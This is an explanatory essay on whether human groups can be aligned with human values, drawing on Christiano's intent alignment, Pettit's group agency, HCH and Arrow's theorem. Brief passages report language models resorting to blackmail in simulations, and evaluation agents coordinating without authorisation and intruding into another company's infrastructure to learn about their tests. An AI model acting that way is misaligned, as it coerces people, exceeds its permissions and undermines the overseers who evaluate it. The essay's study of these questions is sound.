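# Whether groups of people can be aligned with human values

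## What does alignment mean, and why ask it of a group of people?

AI alignment is the problem of building artificial intelligence that does, or at least tries to do, what people want. The phrase came into use around 2016 among researchers thinking about future machines far more capable than people, and engineers now also apply it to the training of ordinary chatbots. Alignment is a relation. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (Jha, Svarc and Bagiński, 2026) points out that anyone who calls a thing aligned has to say what the thing is and what it is aligned to. The thing is usually an AI system, but it does not have to be a machine. One can ask in the same sense whether a company is aligned with its customers, a government with its citizens, or humanity as a whole with human values.

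In economists' models, a principal gives a task to an agent, who is to act on the principal's behalf. The principal is the person or people whose wants or values the agent ought to serve. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (LaCroix, 2026) lists the usual human pairs: employers and employees, shareholders and managers, and citizens and their elected representatives.

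### Trying and succeeding

In *Clarifying “AI Alignment”* (2018), Paul Christiano gives a widely used definition of alignment. An AI, A, is aligned with an operator, H, when "A is trying to do what H wants it to do." People now call this intent alignment to distinguish it from broader uses of the word.

Christiano models alignment on a human assistant who is trying as hard as possible to do what a person, H, wants. The assistant can misunderstand an instruction, fail to foresee a side effect, or foresee it without realising that H would mind. They can even build an unaligned AI while trying to build an aligned one. These mistakes don't make the assistant less aligned, because alignment here describes motives, not knowledge or ability. Learning everything about H would make the assistant better at the job but no more aligned.

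Suppose the assistant believes that H likes apples and goes to the shop for some, when H in fact prefers oranges. Whether the assistant is trying to do what H wants depends on which of two readings we use. On what philosophers call the *de dicto* ("about what is said") reading, it is trying to get whatever H wants, and apples are its guess at what that is. On the *de re* ("about the thing") reading, it is trying to get the particular thing H wants, which is oranges. Only the *de dicto* reading is true of this assistant, and Christiano intends that reading, so he counts the assistant as aligned. He allows that the *de re* reading would be defensible, but it would bring in problems that he thinks are less urgent and likely to need quite different techniques.

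The *de dicto* reading is less lenient than it may seem. An assistant who wants to get H whatever H wants has a reason to find out what that is, so the assistant has to weigh how much the choice matters to H, how confident they are in their current guess, and how annoying a question would be. The assistant can misjudge this too and still be aligned. But if they bring home apples for ten years and never ask what H wants, that gives us some reason to doubt their motive, even if it takes careful tests to tell a weak motive from poor judgement.

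An agent is outcome-aligned with a principal if it brings about what the principal wants, whatever its motive. The buyer of apples is intent-aligned with H but not outcome-aligned. A greengrocer who delivers oranges and cares only about being paid is outcome-aligned with H without being intent-aligned.

People ultimately care about outcomes, so it is useful to have a word for them. But if that is the only word we use, we can't tell whether a bad outcome reflects a lack of goodwill or of competence, because any gain in skill also improves outcomes. Some current usage doesn't separate the two at all. Jha and colleagues identify one such concept in the machine-learning literature, which they call Task Reliability. It counts a system as misaligned insofar as its outputs fall short of the most competent possible outputs in at least one respect. By that standard, probably no person or group has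 ever been fully aligned with anyone, which would leave little to ask about whether groups can be aligned.

### What "wants" covers

"What the principal wants" is also ambiguous. It can mean what the principal wants this agent to do, or it can mean the principal's own goals, which are usually broader. For example, an employer may care a great deal about an ageing father and still not want the company's accountant to visit him. Since an agent can either intend or achieve each of these, "aligned" might mean four different things.

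A made-up charity shows how much a group's results can differ from what its members want. Its donors pay for textbooks in village schools because they want the children to learn to read. The staff want this too, and they buy and deliver the books. But the children learn nothing because the books are in a language that few of them speak, and nobody at the charity has noticed.

The story could go two other ways. In one, the charity has read an evaluation that found no benefit, but it keeps buying books because photographs of books bring in donations. In the other, it has read the same evaluation, tells the donors nothing, and spends their money on tutors, who do teach the children to read.

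| What "aligned" requires | Sincere charity, useless books | Charity that knows the books are useless | Charity that secretly hires tutors |
|---|---|---|---|
| It intends to do what the donors ask | Yes | Yes | No |
| It does what the donors ask | Yes | Yes | No |
| It intends to achieve the donors' true goals | Yes | No | Yes |
| It achieves the donors' true goals | No | No | Yes |

The sincere charity falls short only in the last row, and it does so out of ignorance, like the assistant with the apples. The cynical charity delivers the same books to the same schools with the same result, and differs from the sincere one only in what it is trying to bring about. The charity with the tutors gets the donors what they most wanted by disregarding what they said. Some donors would be grateful for this, but others would be upset enough to call a lawyer.

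The last two rows are often special cases of the first two, particularly where a principal delegates broadly. If the donors really want the charity to work out what would help and then do it, pursuing their true goals is doing what they want. But this doesn't hold where the principal has put limits on the job, as donors do when they earmark a gift. Intent alignment and outcome alignment differ in whether the agent intends or achieves what the principal wants. Whether that want is a request or a deeper goal is a separate question, and a hard one for a group as large as a nation.

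### Why the question comes up

Christiano's example of an aligned agent is a human being. This is a natural choice, because people are the familiar case of general intelligence and often care about one another. Some also care about animals that can't repay or threaten them. People hand important work to strangers every day, usually without coming to harm. *AI alignment is a human problem* (by Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, published by Britain's AI Security Institute) credits social norms and institutions with making such delegation "tolerably safe", and notes that they still do not constrain AI systems.

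The record of people in groups is harder to admire. Uppsala University's *UCDP* (2026) counts 65 conflicts involving at least one state in 2025, the most in any year since its data begin in 1946. Organised violence killed around 244,600 people that year, about 76,500 of them in one-sided violence, including massacres of civilians in Sudan. Groups also do slower damage, such as overfishing. JIRCAS's *World Fisheries and Aquaculture Production Reaches a Record High*, a Japanese research centre's digest of a 2026 United Nations report, puts 62.4 per cent of marine fish stocks within biologically sustainable levels in 2023, so people were overfishing more than a third. The larger fisheries do better, and sustainable stocks supplied 72.6 per cent of the fish landed.

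War and overfishing are different kinds of evidence. Armies kill because someone orders them to, and an army that invades a neighbouring country may be fully intent-aligned with the government that sent it. The people it attacks are not among its principals. By contrast, hardly any fisher wants to empty the sea, but each boat gains from one more day's catch, and every boat loses when the stock collapses. This is a coordination failure, a result that every member of a group likes less than another they could have reached by acting together. Both sets of figures measure outcomes, so we can't tell from them alone what any group was trying to do.

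Sornette, Lera and Wu (2026), in *Why AI Alignment Failure Is Structural*, take a darker view of the human example. They start from simulated scenarios in which language models resorted to blackmail, and they deny that this behavior is an aberration. Human texts are full of ultimatums, unequal treaties and debt traps, and blackmail, they argue, is at the far end of the same continuum as ordinary bargaining, so a model trained on those texts learns the whole range. Knowing the moral rules has never reliably stopped people from coercing one another when they had an incentive to. The argument is theoretical, and they grant that everyday cooperation is pervasive in the same texts, but it is still a good reason not to equate behaving like people with being aligned.

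### What could carry over to AI

If human groups do, on the whole, serve human ends, the lesson for alignment researchers depends on why they do. *Alignment is social*, the abstract of a 2025 talk at the machine-learning conference ICML, describes getting self-interested people to act well towards others as the fundamental alignment problem of human societies. On this account, societies solve it by settling, through formal and informal processes, which behaviour is acceptable and bringing individual conduct into line, rather than by giving everyone the same preferences. The speaker's proposals for AI follow the same pattern, and include juries that oversee what models do and agents that are competent with norms.

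By the 2018 definition this is barely alignment. A clerk who would steal if nobody audited the accounts is not trying to do what the employer wants. The audit makes honesty the better choice for the clerk, so the employer gets a good outcome from an agent who does not share the employer's aims. In economists' idealised model, as LaCroix explains, a principal who has the same information as the agent can write a contract that induces good service even when their goals diverge. But an agent with exactly the right incentives can still act against the principal's wishes when one of them lacks information that the other has. Conflicting aims are therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for trouble between people. Christiano similarly separates alignment, which avoids any divergence of preferences between an AI and its operator, from the wider problem of coping with a divergence, for example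 by using a very secure box. Audits, and much of what courts do, seem to be ways of coping with divergence.

If human groups behave well because their members mostly mean well, researchers should study how people come to care about each other and try to reproduce that in machines. If the groups behave well because someone is checking, researchers should instead copy the checks, which work only under certain conditions.

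Those conditions may not hold for AI. Human institutions depend on lasting identities, reputations and the expectation of meeting again, whereas an operator can copy, replace or reconfigure an AI agent at will. Törnberg (2026), in *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI*, concludes that principles drawn from human institutions are only a starting point, and proposes to test them by running matched populations of agents under different rules. He distinguishes collective capability (what a population of agents can accomplish) from collective alignment (whether its activities stay directed at the objectives and limits that people set). In his opening case, agents gained collective capability without staying aligned. In July 2026 about 1,200 AI agents in OpenAI's internal cybersecurity evaluations found an unauthorised way to communicate. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files,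 divided up their tasks and achieved things that isolated agents probably could not have. About 700 of them also took part in an unauthorised intrusion into the infrastructure of Hugging Face, another AI company, to get information about how the evaluation worked.

Ordinary office work can produce a milder version of this. In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave twelve consultancy and software tasks to both single AI agents and teams of agents built on the same model. On average, the teams did better on the business goals and worse on ethics.

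In a 2021 interview, the podcast host Daniel Filan asked Christiano why an AI with the wrong aims should be so much worse than a really bad employee. Christiano thought the comparison was fair, except that there might be ten such employees for every human. A firm can give one dishonest employee's work to someone else, but a society that had handed nearly all its work to such AIs might find no one else as efficient, and the AIs might by then control the means of replacing them.

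### Three parts of the question

Christiano admits that his definition is imprecise in two places. It is unclear what "trying" means for an AI system, and we cannot simply infer it from the process that shaped the system. Evolution optimised humans for reproductive fitness, for example, but people do not try to maximise it. He considers "what H wants" even more problematic. Both phrases are harder to define when the assistant is replaced by a group.

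The question depends partly on whether a group has aims at all. The table above treats each charity as though it had a single mind, but its trustees, fundraisers and field staff may have different beliefs about the books, and humanity has no trustees. If a group isn't trying to do anything, it can be neither intent-aligned nor misaligned, much as it may be meaningless to ask whether an assistant is aligned if it is too limited to recognise H.

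Another question is whose values count. LaCroix thinks people should ask whether a system is "aligned enough, for whom, and at what cost". The charity answers to its donors, but the children have to use the books. When the agent is humanity as a whole, there is no separate human principal to give instructions, so the standard has to come from among the people being judged.

A group can cause a bad result without being misaligned. For example, a fishing nation that empties its waters may have misjudged the size of the stock, which would be a capability failure. Its fleets may have seen the collapse coming but been unable to agree on a limit. Or the nation may have wanted the fish now and cared little about later. Only the last case would be an alignment failure, meaning a bad result that comes from what the agent is trying to do.

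## Can a group of people be trying to do something?

Saying that a fishing nation wanted its fish now and cared little about later treats the nation as something that can want. Intent alignment requires an agent that tries to do things, and it isn't obvious that a nation, or even a committee, is one. Some philosophers hold that an agent must be able to form an intention and act on it. The Encyclopedia of the Philosophy of Law and Social Philosophy (2024) explains that this view restricts agency to human beings and other systems of the right kind, perhaps animals or computers, and leaves open whether a group can form an intention too.

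Christian List and Philip Pettit have given the best-known argument that some groups can try to do things. It starts from a puzzle about voting, and it does not assume that a group has a spirit or consciousness of its own.

### Three judges and a contradiction

In *Groups with Minds of Their Own*, Pettit (2003) describes a court of three judges hearing a claim for damages. The law makes the defendant liable if and only if the defendant's negligence caused the injury (P) and the defendant had a duty of care towards the injured person (Q). The judges think as follows.

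| | P | Q | P and Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | Yes | No | No |
| Judge B | No | Yes | No |
| Judge C | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each judge is consistent, but the majority accepts P, accepts Q and rejects "P and Q". If one person held all three views, we would say they had made an elementary mistake in logic. The court makes this mistake because A and C form the majority for P, while B and C form the majority for Q. Only C accepts both, so the court rejects "P and Q" by two votes to one.

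The defendant goes free if the judges vote only on liability, but has to pay if they vote separately on P and Q and derive the verdict from the results. The legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager identified this problem in courts, where it is called the doctrinal paradox. Pettit calls the general version the discursive dilemma, because it can arise in any group that tries to give reasons for its decisions.

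A group can even decide to do something that all its members oppose. Suppose that three workers own their company together and have to decide whether to give up a pay rise to buy protection against electric shocks. They agree that they should do it if the danger is serious, the protection would work and they can bear the loss. One worker doubts that the danger is serious, another doubts that the protection would work, and the third doubts that they can bear the loss. Each reason therefore wins by two votes to one. A chair who counts the votes on each reason will announce that the workers are giving up their rise, although all three are against it.

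Many groups never discuss their reasons this neatly. People often vote the same way for different reasons, and then there are no shared premises to vote on. Pettit replies that these groups will still face the dilemma, because a group that keeps making decisions will eventually come to a question that its earlier decisions have already settled.

His example is a political party that has ruled out borrowing. It votes in March on whether to raise taxes, in June on whether to spend more on defence, and in September on whether to spend more on everything else. One member would keep taxes the same, spend more on defence and cut everything else. Another would keep taxes the same, cut defence and spend more on everything else. The third would raise taxes and spend more on both. Each member's plan balances the budget, but if the party takes a majority vote each time, it will promise to spend more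 on both defence and everything else without raising taxes.

### Why a group cannot simply copy its members

In 2002 List and Pettit proved that the trouble goes beyond majority voting. Take any group of two or more people that has to form a view on P, on Q and on "P and Q". It needs a rule that turns the members' views into a view of the group. Suppose we ask the following of the rule:

- It must work for every combination of views that the members might hold, as long as each member is consistent.
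- It must give every member's view the same weight.
- It must settle each proposition by looking only at what the members think about that proposition, and it must do so in the same way for all of them.

No rule that meets these demands always gives the group a complete and consistent view. The theorem is related to Kenneth Arrow's older theorem about ranking options, which matters more for the question of whose values a group should serve.

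The last demand would make the group a copy of its members, because their opinions on each matter would determine the group's. A group that wants to be consistent whatever its members think must therefore sometimes depart from their opinions, give some members more say than others, or leave some questions open. A rule of unanimity leaves questions open, and Pettit sets it aside because a group that used it could not decide many of the things it needs to.

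In practice, groups use rules about which decisions constrain others. A constitution can fix in advance what counts as a reason and which earlier decisions bind later ones, much as precedent does in a court. The party can treat its March and June votes as settled and work out in September what is left to spend. It can also change the March vote, but if it always revised earlier votes, nobody would have any reason to take its commitments seriously.

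A board helps because a few people can keep track of the whole record and correct inconsistencies, while the full membership votes only on general matters. Being small doesn't help by itself, as the example of the three judges shows. The board also has to treat its past decisions as constraints on later ones. The members don't have to vote on every procedure the board follows, and they couldn't, since each vote would need a procedure too. Pettit thinks it is enough that they could object or leave, that everybody knows this, and that they do neither.

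Not every group needs such rules. Pedestrians on a street can contradict one another without causing a problem. A group with a purpose has more reason to be consistent, because if its decisions conflict, the resulting actions can't all advance that purpose. A group that contradicts itself will also struggle to keep its members or impress outsiders. Pettit concludes that groups with a purpose must "collectivize reason", which means applying the standards of consistency to the group's judgements as well as to each member's.

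### What a group agent would be like

Having aims takes more than consistency, since a thermostat is consistent too. Pettit's test is whether a system forms, drops and acts on its beliefs and desires in a roughly rational way. When it finds evidence against a belief, it should tend to drop that belief. If it wants something and believes that a certain action would bring it about, it should tend to take that action, other things being equal. It must do these things often enough for us to rely on it, though not every time. A group that has a shared purpose and keeps its judgements consistent can pass this test.

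Other philosophers have tried to explain group aims by what the members intend and know about each other. On Michael Bratman's account, you and I share an intention to do something when each of us intends that we do it, each of us intends it because we both do, and all of this is common knowledge between us. This describes two people painting a house well, but mutual awareness doesn't give a group consistent aims. A group could meet Bratman's conditions while following a convention that it believes whatever a majority votes for that day, so its views could change at every meeting.

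Pettit describes the resulting group agents as persons of a "bloodless, bounded, and crudely robotic variety". They have no senses or memory of their own, so they rely on what their members have seen or remembered. Their beliefs don't come in degrees of confidence, and they have opinions only on the narrow range of matters that concern their purpose.

The important consequence for alignment is that we can't find out what a group is trying to do by asking each member what they want. The workers' company, for example, is about to do something that none of its owners favours. The same goes for what a group believes. Suppose one field officer at the charity in the previous section has read the evaluation showing that the textbooks are useless, but has never told the trustees. On an account like Pettit's, the charity won't know that they are useless until its procedures allow the finding to influence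 its decisions.

### The sceptical reply

Many people think that only individuals intend things, and that "the company wants" is a convenient way of talking about some of those individuals. How far acting together reduces to the agency of individuals is one of the subject's central concerns, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Shared Agency*.

In the 1970s, Anthony Quinton stated the sceptical view that talk of what a group believes or decides is always an indirect way of talking about its members. For him, to say that the industrial working class is determined to resist a law against trade unions is to say that all or most industrial workers are determined to resist it. This account fits the working class well, but not the three workers with the pay rise. If "the company intends to give up the rise" meant that most of its owners intended to give it up, the statement would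 be false, yet the chair is about to act on that intention.

A sceptic can answer that the three workers would just vote again. They probably would, and the power to do so is theirs, not the company's. Pettit does not deny this. He thinks each person always decides whether to act in the group's name or their own, and that all the facts about the members and their dispositions together determine the group's attitudes.

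Strategic voting gives the sceptic another argument. Under the procedure that puts reasons first, the defendant in the court case has to pay, and Judge A thinks this is wrong. A can prevent it by voting No on P, despite believing P. Then P fails by two votes to one, and the defendant does not have to pay. The court has now found that negligence did not cause the injury, although two of its three judges privately think that it did. A's wishes explain this finding much better than the idea that the court is a single mind weighing evidence.

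This is a strong reason not to rely on group minds when explaining how a group reached a decision, but a weaker reason to deny that the group has aims once it has decided. The finding that A engineered still goes on the record and binds the court next time, and outsiders can complain if the court ignores it. A sceptic who calls a group's aims shorthand also has to say what they are shorthand for. "Most members want this" gives the wrong answer for the workers. A longer paraphrase, about the procedures the members follow and their willingness to carry out the results, gives the right answer, but anyone who accepts it will agree with Pettit about what nearly any given company is trying to do. They will disagree about whether the company is itself an agent, but the alignment question doesn't depend on that.

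### An oracle and a careless user

AI researchers encountered the same problem when discussing how to define alignment. In the comments under *Clarifying “AI Alignment”*, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah welcomed how Christiano's definition separates an AI's motivation from its competence. Wei Dai, a computer scientist who also writes about AI safety, doubted that the two can be separated so neatly and gave an example.

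Dai considered an AI that perfectly imitates a human who sincerely wants to help H. It has that person's good motives and also their limitations. To make it more capable, its builders let it consult an oracle, a superintelligent system that answers questions. Because the imitated human isn't careful enough, the AI eventually asks an unsafe question, and while working on the answer the oracle starts to optimise for something terrible and destroys the world. Dai asked whether this was a failure of motivation, competence, or both.

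Shah first answered that this was clearly a failure of competence. The imitated human would presumably say that it didn't want the world destroyed, and it presumably didn't foresee that its question would do that. It made a mistake, as the assistant with the apples did, though with worse results.

Dai replied that motivation seemed to have failed as well, because once the oracle began its harmful optimisation, the system as a whole was no longer trying to do what H wants. Dai also argued that if safety researchers had worked out beforehand which questions the oracle could safely answer, it would be very strange to say that they had only made one part of the system better at its job and contributed nothing to the alignment of the whole.

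Shah then realized that they had been talking about different things. Shah had been judging the imitated human, while Dai had been judging the human and the oracle together. Shah said that reasoning designed for a single agent should not be applied to the pair at all. If pressed for a verdict, Shah would say that the pair fails on motivation, mostly because it doesn't have a single motivation. Shah would still regard the list of safe questions as making an already intent-aligned imitation more competent.

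This answer would rule out the alignment of groups, and Dai noticed that it would also rule out Christiano's plans for AI. Christiano had proposed to train powerful systems by letting a person consult many copies of a weaker AI, training a faster AI on the results, and repeating the process with the improved AI. This process is meant to approach a system made of many agents, and under this answer the concept of trying doesn't apply to such systems. Dai predicted that Christiano would disagree with Shah.

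Christiano did disagree. He thought that if the idea of trying is useful at all, it fits a group of agents no worse than it fits a single one. A single agent isn't necessarily trying to do only one thing, either. His example was AIXI, a theoretical model of an ideal learner with unlimited computing power, which is supposed to do nothing but maximise its reward. In his view, even AIXI can put a lot of effort into other things, sometimes while it seems to know that they won't bring any reward.

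What matters is whether the system is coherent. If it is, we can talk about the one thing that it is trying to do. If it isn't, it may be trying to do many things, and talk of its one aim may make no sense. As for the human with the oracle, Christiano judged that the pair is not aligned in situations where the human would ask the dangerous questions. (Dai went on to ask whether a system can then be aligned at one time and not at another, a problem that returns with agents that build successors.)

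Shah then withdrew the general claim about systems of many agents. The particular system that Dai had described was incoherent, so nobody could complete the sentence "the system is trying to do ...", but one could still say that it was not intent-aligned. For human groups, this revision means that a group can fail to be intent-aligned without having a bad aim, or even any aim that belongs to the group as a whole.

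### What makes a system coherent

Christiano's example of coherence is a system of many agents that has converged to a Pareto efficient compromise, meaning that no change could make one member better off without making another worse off. He does not fully define the term.

A little mathematics shows why such a compromise should produce a single aim. Write u₁, u₂, ..., uₙ for how much each of the *n* members values an outcome. Assume that the members agree about the facts and that the group can also choose by lottery between its options. Then for any Pareto efficient choice there are weights w₁, w₂, ..., wₙ, none of them negative and not all of them zero, such that the choice makes the sum

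w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + ... + wₙuₙ

as large as possible. The group acts as if it had one goal, in which each member's wishes count for a certain amount. The members might have nothing in common except the bargain. They do have to stick to it, because if the weights change from one decision to the next, then so does the goal.

Pettit asks whether a group keeps its judgements consistent over time, whereas Christiano's example concerns whether its members have settled the conflicts between their wishes. A group could do either without the other. A board, for example, might keep its judgements consistent while following a policy that every member would gladly exchange for another. It seems reasonable to ask for some of both, and to call a system coherent to the extent that its parts work towards one set of aims and correct themselves when they find they aren't.

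### A tree of well-meaning copies

When Shah revised the claim, HCH seemed to be one of the few systems of many agents that would pass. HCH stands for "Humans Consulting HCH", a name that refers to itself because the idea is recursive. Christiano imagines a man called Hugh who has a machine that answers each question exactly as Hugh would if he had such a machine. So Hugh can consult a copy of himself, who can consult further copies, and so on without end. If every copy splits a hard question into easier ones and passes them down, the result is an enormous tree of Hughs working on one problem. Christiano proposed this in 2016 as the best way he knew to precisely specify a person's "enlightened judgment".

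HCH is an especially favorable case for a group that is trying to do something, because its members share the same character and values and don't compete for each other's jobs. Shah thought it plausible that HCH is coherent, but he wasn't sure.

Dai argued that the whole tree need not be trying to help a user, even if the Hugh at the top is. Suppose that Hugh asks the copies below him for a good approximation of the user's utility function, a formula that scores outcomes by how much the user wants them. He then asks which action would score highest. If the formula leaves out an old friendship because no copy thought to ask about it, the highest-scoring action may ruin that friendship. The copies working on the second question are then looking for the action that scores highest on a faulty formula, while the Hugh at the top is still trying to help. Dai blamed incompetence, or a poor grasp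 of how an assistant should leave itself open to correction. Dai added that with a little more incompetence, copies lower in the tree might pursue subgoals that conflict with each other.

Human organisations do this whenever a manager turns a goal into a target and hands the target to people who never see the goal. Remarkably, in Dai's example it happens without any selfishness or difference in values. If a tree of identical, well-meaning people can pull in different directions, then good intentions are not enough to make a group coherent. Its members also need some competence at dividing up the work.

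### Benign systems

Christiano uses another word, "benign", for systems that may not be coherent or that barely resemble agents. A system is benign if it isn't actively optimising for something bad, and malign if it is. He remarks that a window is benign, although it won't protect you from seeing something through it that drives you mad.

Being benign, meaning not optimising for anything bad, is a much weaker condition than being aligned. A window is benign, but it isn't trying to help anyone. A benign AI may still cause a catastrophe through incompetence, and so may a benign group. For example, a fishing fleet can empty the sea of fish even though none of its crews is optimising for anything bad.

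The word "benign" is useful because "aligned" gives odd results for things that have no aims. In the same exchange, Christiano offered a more careful definition, in which A is aligned with H if everything A is trying to do is what H wants. Read literally, this makes a puddle aligned with everybody, since the puddle isn't trying to do anything. Under Shah's revised reasoning, the puddle would not be intent-aligned with anyone. Dai's oracle is not aligned with H on either account, because it has an aim that H would hate. For groups with no aims, it is better to ask whether they are benign and what they cause than whether they are intent-aligned.

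### From firms to crowds

Human groups differ widely in how coherent they are. The following order runs from the most coherent to the least.

| Group | How it settles what to do | What happens when its decisions conflict | Can one say what it is trying to do? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firm | A board and officers act under a charter | The board can notice and choose | Usually |
| State | Several bodies share power under a constitution | Courts and budgets resolve some conflicts and leave others | On some matters |
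| Humanity | States make treaties on a few matters | Usually nothing | Rarely |
| Market | People agree on one trade at a time | Prices move, but nobody reviews the result | No |
| Crowd | It doesn't | Nothing | No |

A firm has a fairly narrow purpose and people whose job is to keep its decisions consistent. Its departments may still work against each other, as when the sales staff promise a product that the engineers have refused to build. But somebody in the firm has the authority to discover this and stop it. A firm where nobody had that authority would belong lower in the table.

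A state has similar machinery but many more purposes. One ministry may subsidise tobacco farmers while another pays for campaigns against smoking, and this can go on for decades without anyone having to choose between the two. In wartime the same state may have a single command and an aim everyone can name. So it may be trying to win a war without trying to do anything in particular about tobacco.

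The state is also distinct from its population. An opinion poll may find that people want lower taxes, more defence and more of everything else. Pettit points out that we can't criticise the populace for this inconsistency as we could a party, since each person polled may be consistent and the populace has no way of checking and correcting its collective opinions.

*The other superintelligence*, an undated personal essay, rejects such distinctions. It argues that countries and cultures are intelligent agents because no reasonable definition would exclude them. They know more than any individual, it says, they act on the world, and no individual can stop them. But Pettit's test is a reasonable definition, and it excludes many of them. Knowledge and power don't show that a culture's goals are consistent, or that it responds when they conflict.

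Markets are harder to classify. Economists have proved that under ideal conditions, with perfect competition and no costs to third parties, trade leads to a Pareto efficient outcome. An ideal market would therefore look as if it were maximising a weighted sum of what people want, with more weight on people who have more to spend. That resembles Christiano's example of a coherent system. But nobody in the market has agreed to the overall outcome as a compromise, and the market has no judgements that anyone could ask it to stand by, so it doesn't seem to count as trying to do something. Real markets also often fail to reach the efficient outcome, as overfishing shows.

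In an example from the philosopher John Searle, people scattered around a park all run to the same shelter when it starts to rain. Each of them is trying to stay dry, and saying that the crowd wants to stay dry is only shorthand, in Quinton's sense, for saying that each person does.

Humanity has no board, and no court that can bind everyone, but on a few matters it comes close to having an aim. Every member state of the United Nations has ratified the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which commits them to phasing out gases that damage the ozone layer, and they have amended it several times as the evidence changed. It is almost literally true that humanity is trying to protect the ozone layer. By contrast, the people fighting the wars of 2025 had aims, many of them directly opposed, but humanity as a whole was not trying to fight those wars or to stop them.

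## Whose values would a group be measured against?

Even a group with a clear aim can be aligned with some people and not with others. AI researchers often don't say which people they mean. In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) read 94 widely cited papers on aligning AI with human values and found that 79 per cent neither defined nor described values, and 91 per cent named no particular group of humans whose values the AI should follow. We have to say whose values are the standard when we judge a group of humans, even if "human values" sounds definite enough for judging a machine.

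The main candidates are the group's own members, the people it affects, everyone alive, and people as they would be if they knew more and had thought longer.

### One company, three verdicts

*Aligned with Whom?* (Korinek and Balwit, 2022) distinguishes between direct and social alignment. An AI system is directly aligned if its goals are consistent with those of its operator, regardless of its effects on others. It is socially aligned if its goals are consistent with those of society as a whole, counting the welfare of everyone it affects. The difference lies in externalities, which are effects on people who haven't agreed to them and don't pay or receive anything for them.

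In one of their examples, Mark builds a system that recommends posts on a social network and tells it to maximise the time people spend there. The system makes them more politically polarised. If this dismays Mark, the system has failed at direct alignment, because he gave it a narrower goal than the one he had. If he finds out and carries on, the same software does the same harm, but it is now doing what its operator wants, so the failure is one of social alignment.

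Korinek and Balwit call anything an agent if it is useful to describe it as pursuing goals, and they include businesses, universities and governments. So we can apply their distinction to a company, with its owners in place of the operator. Imagine a dye works in a small town, with owners who live elsewhere and want a profit. Its managers are considering three decisions.

| Decision | Owners | Staff | Neighbours |
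|---|---|---|---|
| Run the old machines all night, at double pay | For | For | Against |
| Replace half the staff with quieter machines | For | Against | For |
| Buy an expensive filter to keep dye out of the river | Against | For | For |

A company that does what its owners want will make the first two decisions and reject the filter. It will be directly aligned, but its staff and its neighbours will each have a complaint.

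It isn't obvious who counts as a member of this company. The law may give the owners the final say, but the staff spend their days there. In the workers' company of the previous section, the owners and the staff were the same three people, and the company still nearly failed them all by giving up a pay rise that each wanted to keep. A group fails its members only if it is trying to do something they don't want. This test is useful for members but offers little protection to anyone else, since a gang of burglars that divides its loot fairly would pass it.

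A group can harm the people it affects without failing them. If the managers don't know that the dye is toxic, we can't yet say that they are disregarding the town. Society also accepts some harms. Korinek and Balwit consider two corporations competing fiercely for each other's customers. An AI system that serves one corporation's workers, shareholders and suppliers hurts the other corporation, but most societies allow competition that is lawful and benefits consumers. The system can therefore be aligned with society while greatly harming some of its members. Social alignment means achieving the balance of benefits and harms that society would choose, which will rarely involve no harm at all. The dye works can take a competitor's customers without failing society, but it probably does fail society if it knowingly poisons the river.

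If the owners cared about everyone else as much as themselves, direct and social alignment would coincide. But Korinek and Balwit warn that an altruist who is mistaken about what society wants, or doesn't notice when that changes, becomes a dictator. For example, kind owners might close the dye works to save the river when the town would rather have kept the jobs.

### Three households and a cycle

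They could ask the town first, but the town may not have an answer. Suppose the town buys the dye works, and three households vote on whether to keep it where it is, move it to the woods, or close it.

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Household A | Keep | Move | Close |
| Household B | Move | Close | Keep |
| Household C | Close | Keep | Move |

Household A works at the dye works. Household B would like the town to have the jobs but can't bear the smell. Household C wants the dye works gone but would rather put up with it than lose the woods.

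If the households vote on two options at a time, A and C prefer keeping the works to moving it, A and B prefer moving it to closing it, and B and C prefer closing it to keeping it. Each option loses to another by two votes to one, so the majority's preferences form a cycle even though each household's ranking is consistent. The Marquis de Condorcet described such cycles in 1785.

The town could vote between two of the options and then between the winner and the third. But whichever option it leaves out of the first vote will win the second. Whoever sets the agenda can therefore get any result they like, and could truthfully report that a majority had voted for it.

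In 1950, Kenneth Arrow proved that the problem isn't peculiar to majority voting. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* gives four conditions that we might want a rule for combining people's rankings to meet:

- It can handle any rankings that people might have, as long as each person's ranking is coherent.
- If everybody prefers one option to another, so does the group.
- There is no single person whose strict preferences the group always shares.
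- How the group ranks two options depends only on how its members rank those two.

If there are at least two people and three options, no rule meets all four conditions and always gives the group a complete and consistent ranking. Majority voting meets the conditions, but as the town discovered, it doesn't always produce such a ranking.

We can't define humanity's values as whatever ranking a fair rule would produce from everyone's preferences, because no rule that is fair in Arrow's sense will produce a ranking in every case. But that doesn't mean groups never have a collective preference.

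Majority voting gives a consistent ranking for some sets of preferences. Duncan Black showed that this is true for an odd number of voters if the options form a line, like tax rates from low to high, and each voter likes an option less the further it is from their favourite in either direction. Morreau (2025) points out in *Notes to Arrow's Theorem* that the preferences in Condorcet's cycle can't fit this pattern. In the town, whichever option we put in the middle of the line, one household ranks it last.

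Arrow's theorem is also about rankings, which don't record how strongly people feel. A rule that added up how much each outcome is worth to each person, like the weighted sum in the previous section, would never produce a cycle. But somebody would have to decide how A's lost wages compare with B's bad nights, and A and B may disagree about who should decide.

The most important exception here is that people who disagree about nearly everything can still agree on what to avoid. If the town had a fourth option, letting the dye seep into the well, all three households would rank it last. The town still couldn't rank the first three options, but it would prefer each of them to the fourth. Korinek and Balwit call this a partial ordering and use it to define social alignment. A system is socially aligned if its choices fit the ordering that society does have, and it violates social alignment if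 they contradict it. The ordering doesn't determine what the system should choose where society is divided.

They would relax the standard from universal to nearly universal agreement, since a few people will object to almost anything. In theory, this allows cycles again. For example, twenty voters could rank twenty options in the same order, except that each voter starts one place further down the list than the voter before and wraps around at the end. Each option would then beat the next by nineteen votes to one, and the last would beat the first by the same margin. However, it would be very surprising if people's preferences about a poisoned well were opposed in this way.

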